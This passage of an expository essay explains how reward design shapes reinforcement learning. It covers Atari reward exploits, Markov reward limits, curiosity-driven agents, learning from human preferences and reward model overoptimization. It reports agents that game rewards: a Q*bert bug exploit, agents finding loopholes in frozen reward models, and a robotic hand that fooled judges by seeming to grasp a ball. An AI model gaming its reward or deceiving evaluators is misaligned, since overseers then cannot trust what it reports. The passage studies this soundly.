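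Atari games have similar problems. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks with an evolution strategy, which makes many random variations of a network, plays a game with each and combines the ones that score best. In Q*bert, the player is supposed to complete levels by jumping between platforms. One trained network scored some points and then stopped progressing through the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

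Another network found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped around in a way that looked random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the second level. The human tester scored 13,455 and MuZero scored 72,276. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why the bug occurred. The trick was unreliable, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs.

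The Q*bert score was external and fixed, because the game's code awarded the points and the network couldn't edit it. The million points were a mistake if the aim was a program that plays Q*bert well, but not if the aim was just the highest possible score. Karpathy was talking about Go when he called a reward "impossible to game", and the description doesn't apply to every game with a score.

Even in Go, where nobody can dispute who won, the result of the game is the right reward only for someone who wants a program that wins. A teacher might prefer a program that keeps the game close and gives the student interesting problems, and a reward based only on winning is wrong for that purpose.

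### A Tennis score of zero

Human-normalised scores can mislead researchers in a similar way. MuZero's average score in Tennis was 0.00, which doesn't sound like superhuman play. But random play scored −23.84 and the human tester scored −8.27, so the normalised score is

(0 + 23.84) / (−8.27 + 23.84) = 153%

MuZero averaged exactly zero in Tennis over a thousand runs. That was enough to make Tennis one of the 51 games in which it beat the human, although an earlier program, Ape-X, had scored 24. The zero could mean that MuZero's matches were evenly balanced, or that it had found a way to avoid losing points without winning any.

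The percentage depends heavily on how well one human tester played, so it doesn't measure how close a program is to mastering a game. Even a perfect score can come to little more than 100%, as it did in Pong. In Skiing, a perfect run would be worth only 108%, based on the best possible score of −3,272 given by Badia and colleagues.

Averages can also hide failures, because an enormous score in one game can make up for complete failure in another. Badia and colleagues therefore also capped each game's score at 100% before averaging. Of the six programs they compared, MuZero had the highest ordinary mean and median but the lowest capped mean, at 89.9%, compared with 94.3% for R2D2 and 100% for Agent57. The capped mean is more informative about how well a method copes with different kinds of reward.

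### Goals that no reward can express

A better score could have fixed each of the incorrect rewards described so far. For example, a designer who wanted the boat to finish the race could have rewarded finishing. But no score can express some goals, at least if the reward has the standard form.

That form is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks such a reward can capture. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the agent's task is to choose a different action in each state.

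Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a red room and a blue room, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. We want it to press different buttons in the two rooms, but don't mind which button it presses in which room. Let the rewards for buttons 1 and 2 be a and b in the red room, and c and d in the blue room.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1, blue 2 | Yes | a + d |
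| Red 2, blue 1 | Yes | b + c |
| Red 1, blue 1 | No | a + c |
| Red 2, blue 2 | No | b + d |

The total rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest total, the unacceptable ones must match them. Discounting doesn't help, since it only multiplies each room's rewards by a fixed weight.

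Designers can get around this by adding history to the state. If the state includes the last button pressed, they can reward the robot for pressing a different one. The longer history that MuZero received in chess served a similar purpose. Designers can also use a reward made up of several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind characterises it.

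Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a task and a small, fully known environment and either produces a suitable Markov reward or proves that none exists. When they tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, nearly every kind of environment they tested had some sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a reward could express them.

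The result bears on the reward hypothesis, Sutton's proposal that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and require five things of those preferences:

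- Completeness: for any two options, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A or C is better than one that gives B or C with the same probabilities.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
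- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1, which can depend only on the event.

The first four are the standard conditions for representing preferences by a utility, a number for each outcome whose average ranks the gambles. They are enough to give a reward for each step, namely the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward exactly when it meets all five conditions. Its utility u then satisfies

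u(event, then history) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(history)

The fifth condition excludes another task from Abel and colleagues, which is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid. After a step left, another step left is better than a step right, but after a step right the preference reverses. Under the condition, adding an event at the start can shrink a preference or leave it the same size, but cannot reverse it. The problem would go away if the state included the direction of the last move.

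Failures of the other conditions are harder to repair. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car want it to arrive quickly but wouldn't accept even the smallest added risk of killing someone in return. This violates continuity, because no gamble between arriving sooner and killing someone is exactly as good as arriving later. They might also think that two values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out such goals.

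Winning at Go or chess meets all five conditions, but someone still has to choose the reward values. With −1, 0 and +1, a draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A chess player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would want a higher value for a draw.

A proof that a suitable reward exists also doesn't specify that reward. Abel and colleagues cite an example from earlier work of a household robot that needs one penalty for scuffing a wall and another for dropping a clean fork. A consistent set of penalties might well express what the owner wants, but the owner would have trouble writing it down.

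### Building a win or loss for video compression

Engineers sometimes have to construct a reward for a task that doesn't come with one. Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022) did this in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, when they applied MuZero to a real product. VP9 is a video format that many streaming services use. At each point in a video, the encoding software chooses a setting that controls how much detail to keep. More detail improves the picture but uses more data. The goal is the best quality for the whole video without exceeding a target bitrate, the amount of data per second.

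If the reward were quality minus a penalty for going over the target, no single size of penalty would suit every video, because some videos are much harder to fit within a target than others. A penalty that is about right for a recorded lecture might be far too weak or too strong for a football match.

Mankowitz and colleagues instead had MuZero compete against its own past results. A new attempt counts as a win if it is better than past performance, and as a loss otherwise. Suppose earlier attempts at a clip stayed within the data target and reached a quality of 38. A new attempt that reaches 38.4 within the target would win, while one that reaches 39 by exceeding the data target would lose. The program needs only a rule for deciding which of two attempts is better, not an exchange rate between quality and data.

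This also solves the problem of frequency, much as self-play does in Go. A past version of the program is an opponent of about the right strength whether the video is easy or hard, so wins and losses should both be common. The reward is less fixed than an Atari score, since the same encoding could win early in training and lose later. But the rule that compares two encodings stays the same, as the rules of Go do while the opponent improves.

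The resulting program made videos 6.28% smaller on average at the same quality than the standard encoder's own method did, and was better at keeping to the target bitrate. Quality here means PSNR, a measure of how closely the pixels match the original video. Viewers may well notice a small error in a face more than a larger one in the grass, so the reward is only as accurate as PSNR is at measuring the quality viewers see. Mankowitz and colleagues could build their contest because a computer can measure both PSNR and bitrate after every attempt.

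## Learning without an external reward

Suppose a program watches a million games of Go between players who move at random. It sees every move, every capture and the two passes that end each game, but never the result. It might be watching ordinary Go, or the reversed game in which the lower total wins. Only the scoring differs, so any record of play is exactly as probable under one as under the other:

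P(record | Go) = P(record | reversed Go)

If the odds between the two games start out even, then by Bayes' rule they are still even after a million games, or a billion. By then the program could predict the effect of every move perfectly, and it would have no idea which player had won. (Expert players would give the game away, since the program could infer the goal from the moves they preferred. But then the information comes from people who already knew the goal.)

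The thought experiment suggests that a program can learn dynamics without a reward, but not the goal. Researchers have tested both claims.

### Exploring before anyone names a goal

Without the charger in the corridor, the robot can still try left and right on each of the five squares, and after ten observations it knows where every action leads. If someone then puts a charger on square 5 or square 1, the robot can work out the best policy without taking another step.

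Larger environments are harder, because actions can have random effects and some states are difficult to reach. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploring is enough. Their agent first plays a number of episodes, recording only the states it visits and the actions it takes. Someone then specifies a reward, and the agent must find a good policy for it using only the recording.

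To cover the environment, the agent practices reaching each state at each time step. It assigns a reward of 1 to being in that state at that step and 0 to everything else, and uses a standard algorithm to learn a policy for getting there. It then plays many episodes, picking among these policies at random, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and plans with the estimates. It can ignore a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes, because such a state hardly affects any policy's total reward.

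Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this recording is good enough for any number of rewards, even ones an adversary designs after the exploring is over. For each reward, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible total. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes it needs is at most proportional to

H⁵S²A / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. They also prove that no method can manage with fewer than about S²AH²/ε². An agent that knows the reward in advance needs only about SAH²/ε², so not knowing the goal multiplies the cost by S. In an environment with 100 states, that means roughly 100 times as much exploring, though the agent only has to do it once. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the extra factor of S disappears if the agent has to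 be ready for only N rewards instead of every possible one. The cost then grows with the logarithm of N.

These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for Go, which has far more positions than any program could visit. And the agent did train on rewards while exploring, although it generated them itself.

### Dreamer and Plan2Explore

Agents that work from images need a model that generalises between states, but without a score, a MuZero-style model would learn almost nothing from Atari screens. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, has a model that learns from the images. It compresses each image into a hidden state, predicts the next hidden state, and is trained to reconstruct the image from it. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, all the information about an observation has to pass through Dreamer's hidden state, whereas MuZero has no such requirement. Dreamer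 has no tree search and instead trains a policy network on long sequences of events that its model generates.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, tested how much the reward contributed to the model. When reward predictions no longer shaped the hidden states, the agent did better on 15 games, worse on 22 and about the same on 18. Images alone were apparently enough to build a fairly good model, but the policy still trained on predicted rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) kept image reconstruction in the third version and used the same settings for every benchmark, from Atari-style games to robot control.

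Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, removed the reward from the exploration phase altogether. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses Dreamer's model together with five small networks that each predict a summary of the next image. The networks start with different weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about situations the agent hasn't met. The agent's reward while exploring is the variance of their predictions:

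disagreement = Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction and K is 5. If the five networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some feature of the next image, the disagreement is 10/4 = 2.5. After the agent has tried the action many times, they might predict 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, and the disagreement falls to 0.005. Plan2Explore looks for disagreement inside its model, so it can head for places it expects to be informative before it has visited them.

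Sekar and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent received only camera images. After 3.5 million steps of exploring, they gave the agent a reward function. The agent used the function to label its old recordings with rewards, then trained a policy entirely inside the model, with no further practice in the simulator. It scored 564 on average, compared with 695 for Dreamer, which had received the task's reward throughout, and 342 for a version that explored with random actions.

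Results on individual tasks differed widely from the average. Plan2Explore scored 433 to Dreamer's 337 at making a one-legged robot hop, but only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. An agent that doesn't know its task has to spread its practice over everything the robot can do, and some tasks probably need more of one kind of practice than it got.

One Plan2Explore experiment is close to reversed Go. Dreamer learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then had to produce a policy for running backward. The new reward reversed the sign of the speed, but the cheetah's body worked as before. Dreamer did about as badly as an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well at running in both directions and at two kinds of flip, and Dreamer beat it only at running forward.

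Dreamer's model predicts images, so it isn't limited to what the reward depends on. Dreamer presumably failed because of its data, since a cheetah that practises running forward rarely produces examples of running backward. A reward can therefore narrow a model both through the predictions the model is trained to make and through the experience the agent collects.

### Adding observations to MuZero

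MuZero's own model also improves when training uses observations. The change that helped EfficientZero most was adding a consistency loss. The dynamics function predicts the hidden state that will follow an action. When the next screen is available, the representation function turns it into a hidden state too, and training moves the prediction towards this second state. Training doesn't adjust the second state to match the prediction, because the network could then satisfy the loss by giving every screen the same hidden state. Ye and colleagues point out that a reward is one number, while a hidden state has at least a few hundred, so each step provides far more training signal.

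Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to redraw the screen from the hidden states of two finished models, one with the consistency loss and one without. The decoder could redraw the current screen with both models, but it could redraw predicted screens only with the model that had the consistency loss.

The benefit depends on the task. *LightZero* (2023) found the loss critical for ordinary image input but only slightly helpful in Lunar Lander, where the observation is a short list of numbers. When Guei and colleagues switched the loss on and off in Go and Breakout, they saw no clear trend in playing strength.

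In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) separated two things that a better model might help with. The first was playing new levels of a familiar game. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 Atari-like games, and it averaged 0.50 on unseen levels, where 1 is the maximum possible score. Training it to redraw the screen raised this to 0.57, and training it to predict its own future hidden states, much as EfficientZero does, raised it to 0.64. With only 10 training levels, there was little improvement.

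Anand and colleagues also tested whether MuZero could cope with a new reward in a familiar environment, using a simulated robot arm. After training on 45 tasks, such as picking up or pushing an object, MuZero succeeded 77% of the time on those tasks but only 18% of the time on new ones. Training it to redraw the image as well made almost no difference (75% and 19%). They suggest that the model may have overemphasised whatever mattered for the old tasks, because its practice data came from them. They also note that an agent that already knows the dynamics must still discover what the reward is, and that this may be the main obstacle.

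### Agents trained only on curiosity

Plan2Explore eventually received a reward. The best evidence that an agent can do without one comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, who trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and never gave them the score. The agent's only reward was its own prediction error:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

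where x is the current screen, a is the action, φ(x′) is a numerical summary of the next screen, and f is the agent's prediction of that summary. The agent therefore earns more by doing things whose consequences it can't yet predict.

Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that a game had ended, so their agents received a loss only as another change of screen. They did this because the signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

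Even so, curious agents outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they summarised the screen. Some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent playing 2,048 copies of the game in parallel reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Curiosity alone can lead an agent to score points in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and the ball harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks, which earns points. The agent also learns to stay alive, because running out of lives resets the game to a full wall that it has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because the game's designers encourage players to continue by rewarding progress with something new. Similarly, in Montezuma's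 Revenge, the key that earns points also opens the door to new rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), an agent with no access to the score found 21 rooms in one run.

If that explanation is right, these agents did have outside help. They didn't receive the score, but the game's designers had arranged it so that novelty and points usually came together. In games where novelty and points don't coincide, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

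Curiosity also fails when something is unpredictable and unimportant. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, but agents with added curiosity usually did. The researchers then added a television and a button that let the agent switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal. Even a perfect model can't predict a random channel. If the prediction error is measured in bits, a television that picks from eight equally likely channels gives a curious agent a reward of 3 bits per press forever, while a fully explored corridor gives none.

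Plan2Explore's disagreement reward avoids this trap in principle. With enough data, all five networks predict the same average picture for the television, and the disagreement disappears. But it also disappears once the agent has learned to predict a game, which leaves the agent no reason to play that game well.

A curious agent learned to play Pong skilfully without trying to win. Its games got longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. Continuing a rally earned it more curiosity reward than winning the point, which would end the rally. When Burda and colleagues had curious agents control both paddles, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

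### Has curiosity alone reached superhuman play?

As of late 2026, no agent trained only on intrinsic reward appears to have reached superhuman play at Go or chess, or across a wide range of video games. An agent driven by curiosity may still outscore the human tester in a game where the tester did poorly, such as Breakout.

Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a newer curiosity-only agent on 18 Atari games. It beat Burda and colleagues' method in 16 of them but scored below the human tester in all nine that appear in Ye and colleagues' list of human scores.

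| Game | Random play | Burda and colleagues' method | Santana and colleagues | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 29 | 35 | 245 | 303 |
| Asterix | 210 | 110 | 2,465 | 8,503 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 380 | 1,358 | 6,952 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 88 | 402 | 42,055 |

Santana and colleagues also gave the newer agent a hint about the goal by treating each death as the end of the game. But in Solaris, where points come long after the actions that earn them, it scored 1,658 and Burda and colleagues' method scored 2,190, both without training on the score. MuZero, which did train on it, scored 57.

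Stronger recent agents use intrinsic reward but keep the game score. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports superhuman results on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, using the score plus a curiosity reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, which learns a set of skills from its observations alone. Each skill moves the agent towards a distant part of the game. A separate network learns from the game score when to use a skill and when to use an ordinary joystick action. Wayfarer set a record on ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with its largest gains in games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

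Belikov (2026) says in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and research agenda, that every existing intrinsic objective has characteristic failures. For example, empowerment rewards an agent for being where its actions can lead to many different outcomes. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent maximising empowerment may stay in a small area where it has plenty of options and never use them for anything.

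### Why observations can't correct a goal

The next observation corrects a wrong prediction about dynamics. If the robot's model predicts that going right from square 3 leads to square 2, the robot can go right, see that it is on square 4, and adjust the model.

Suppose the model is perfect but the goal is wrong. The owner wants the robot on square 5, and the robot is trying to reach square 1. It moves left from square 3 to square 2 and then to square 1, and its model predicts both moves correctly. The robot therefore has no prediction error to learn from. Even if its model had been less accurate, improving it would only have made the robot reach the wrong end of the corridor more reliably.

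An agent could learn to predict a game's score without learning that it should make the score large. Most Atari games show the score on the screen, so an agent that learns to predict the screen could learn to predict the score too. But predicting the digits correctly doesn't reveal whether a larger or smaller number is better. On a racing game's clock, for example, a smaller number is better.

In *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, Li (2026) hid the environment's reward and had the agent work out its own from its prediction errors. The agent still relied on a fixed formula that counts it as good when prediction errors shrink after an action and as bad when they persist or grow. It succeeded 99.9% of the time at Taxi, a simple task of collecting and delivering passengers, and 55% of the time at balancing a pole. Agents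 that used prediction error or novelty as their reward did far worse. Changing the formula's coefficients left 92% to 94% of the agent's top-ranked actions the same, while reversing its sign changed all of them.

The sign plays the same role for the agent as the rule that determines the winner in Go. Li chose it for the sensible reason that a creature generally does well to return to a predictable state, and it happened to suit these tasks. But the agent's observations would have been just as consistent with the opposite sign, and its predictor would have learned from them equally well.

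The claim that reward is irreplaceable is therefore too broad. Without an external reward, an agent can learn dynamics, explore before anyone has chosen a reward, and become quite skilled if novelty in its environment happens to coincide with progress. But it can't learn from its predictions what goal it should pursue. This also applies to animals, even though, as Belikov points out, nature doesn't define a reward function for them. Their preferences came from evolution, which selected among their ancestors by a standard that no individual animal could learn by predicting what it would see next.

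## Replacing the game score with human judgement

A program could not learn from watching play whether the game was ordinary Go or reversed Go, but a person who knows the goal can tell it. Suppose we show that person two finished boards and ask which is better for Black. If the person is right 90% of the time, one answer moves the odds between the two games from even to 9 to 1, and three answers that favor the same game move them to 729 to 1.

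Most goals aren't a choice between two known candidates. Researchers therefore use many human judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts what reward an outcome deserves, and the agent trains on its output instead of a score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) sorts training methods by which parts are given and which are learned. Every method in its table has either an external reward or a record of behaviour or preferences to learn from. A reward model can replace the score, but someone still has to supply the goal in another form.

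### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. The program picked pairs of clips from the agent's play, and a person chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell". A reward model trained on these answers, and the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. The agent's play and training, the comparisons and the reward model's training all ran at the same time.

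The model predicts each choice with a logistic formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards for each step in clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the model assigns a 73% probability to the person choosing A. The loss is −log of the probability assigned to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the total for the other. The gradient with respect to these totals is almost three times as large if the person picks B, because the model assigned that choice a lower probability.

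This is the same idea as an Elo rating. A lead of 2.3 in total reward is equivalent to 400 Elo points. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a standard range. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73% to 71%.

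### Atari without the score

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games. They blacked out the score on the screen and hid the signals for losing a life or ending a game. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then judged clips of play. They were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen". An agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons, which took about five hours to make and covered less than 1% of its play.

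The benchmark was the same kind of agent trained on the real score, not a human player. With a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more points, agents needed only 3,300 comparisons to match or nearly match that benchmark in BeamRider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but didn't reach it. Human judges usually worked about as well as the simulated one or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, an agent with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human judgement worked better than the score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, but the judges gave it credit for getting closer.

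The method also worked when the task had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of an expert player. Their agent first imitated the expert, then improved by training on a reward model. They tried between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons in each of nine games, mostly with a simulated judge. The table gives average scores for 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus some automatic ones that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early play.

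| Game | Expert | Agent with reward model | Similar agent with real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

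Ibarz and colleagues count the agent's play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The agent also beat the expert's average in Breakout, but its results varied widely between runs. It fell short of the expert in the other six games, sometimes by a huge margin. Without the expert's recordings, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The reward model can't learn anything from two clips in which nobody scores, so rare points are as much of a problem for a learned reward as for a real one.

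Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment with human judges. They did better than the simulated judge only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human judges gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, and they also had different goals from the games' designers. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the agent down for dying, though dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

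### What happened when the judging stopped

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their real score collapsed. When judging continued throughout training, such tricks soon appeared in the clips and the judge marked them down.

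Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

These failures matter for the claim that an externally fixed reward is the one part of training that nothing can replace. A frozen reward model is external and fixed, yet it failed because it was wrong in situations that the new agents reached. In the version that worked, the agent's play determined which clips the judge saw, and the judge's answers kept changing the reward. It therefore seems more important that a reward be correct in every situation the agent reaches than that it be fixed, although the rules of Go provide a reward that is both.

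### How an agent can outplay its judges

An agent trained on people's judgements isn't limited to their level of play, because recognising better play is often easier than producing it. Someone with slow reactions may lose every game of Pong but can still see which paddle missed the ball. The agent gets its skill from millions of attempts, and the judge only has to say which attempts went better. The best example is Enduro, where Ibarz and colleagues report that their agents were superhuman in every condition, including the runs with human judges.

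The judges needn't be very reliable either, as long as their mistakes are random. If they prefer the better of two clips 60% of the time, a reward model with enough comparisons will learn to score that clip higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A perfect judge would produce a larger gap, but the ranking is still correct. If they prefer the worse clip 60% of the time because it looks more impressive, the model will learn to score the better clip 0.41 lower, and more comparisons will only reinforce the error.

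This advantage disappears when judges can't see what makes one option better. A weak Go player comparing two opening moves must guess consequences that may be a hundred moves away. An agent trained on those guesses would learn to play moves that look good to weak players. The same player could count a finished board almost perfectly, and an agent trained on those counts could become far stronger than the player, but only because the player would be applying the scoring rule.

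Judges can also be fooled about an outcome they can see. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

### Many rewards fit the same evidence

Even unlimited evidence from perfect experts can leave the reward uncertain, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Researchers first studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell partly characterised the ambiguity in 2000, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call inverse reinforcement learning inherently ill-posed because of it.

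In the corridor, a robot that always goes right may do so because the charger on square 5 earns it points. It would behave the same way if the charger were worth nothing and it lost a point with every step, because reaching the charger ends the run. If every reward were zero, going right would be as good as anything else.

Inferring a goal from behaviour also requires an assumption about how competent the player is. An expert's moves in Go could come from someone who wants to win and plays well, or from someone who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. The moves fit both explanations equally well, even though the second sounds absurd. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

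*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of several kinds. If judges make mistakes exactly as the logistic formula assumes, comparing clips of every length determines the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. The mistakes help because their frequency shows how close two clips are in reward. If judges choose clip A 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1, and if they choose it 95% of the time, its reward is higher by about 3.

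If a judge compared pairs of outcomes and never made mistakes, the answers would reveal only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one was than another. Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem with their simulated judge, which gave the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. The order may not be enough when chance is involved. Comparing pairs of finished chess games would establish that a win is better than a draw and a draw better than a loss, but not whether to accept a draw or take an even gamble between winning and losing.

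Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because the agent can learn any of several rewards that lead to the same best policy. But the choice can matter when the environment changes. If someone adds an exit next to square 1 that also ends the run, a robot rewarded for reaching the charger should ignore the exit, but one penalised for each step should go to whichever is closer. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that can depend on the next state. If an agent learns its reward from an expert's behaviour, the reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Go's scoring rule avoids this problem because it gives a result for any board, including boards that no sensible player would reach.

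### How optimising a learned reward backfires

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how hard an agent can pursue a learned reward before the results get worse. They used language models that answer written instructions. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between answers.

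They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. In both cases the true quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

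R is the gain in true quality, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. The constant α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.90, the best of 100 gains 1.18 and the best of 1,000 gains 1.25. The gain peaks at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 gains only 1.16, because the larger pool contains more answers that the proxy overrates.

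Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true quality should keep rising at half the speed of the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy could learn to reward length, and the policy would then produce answers that are far too long. MuZero's learned model had a similar weakness, since it was least accurate away from familiar play.

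Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a checklist. In one medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

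But the fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

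√min(log M, K)

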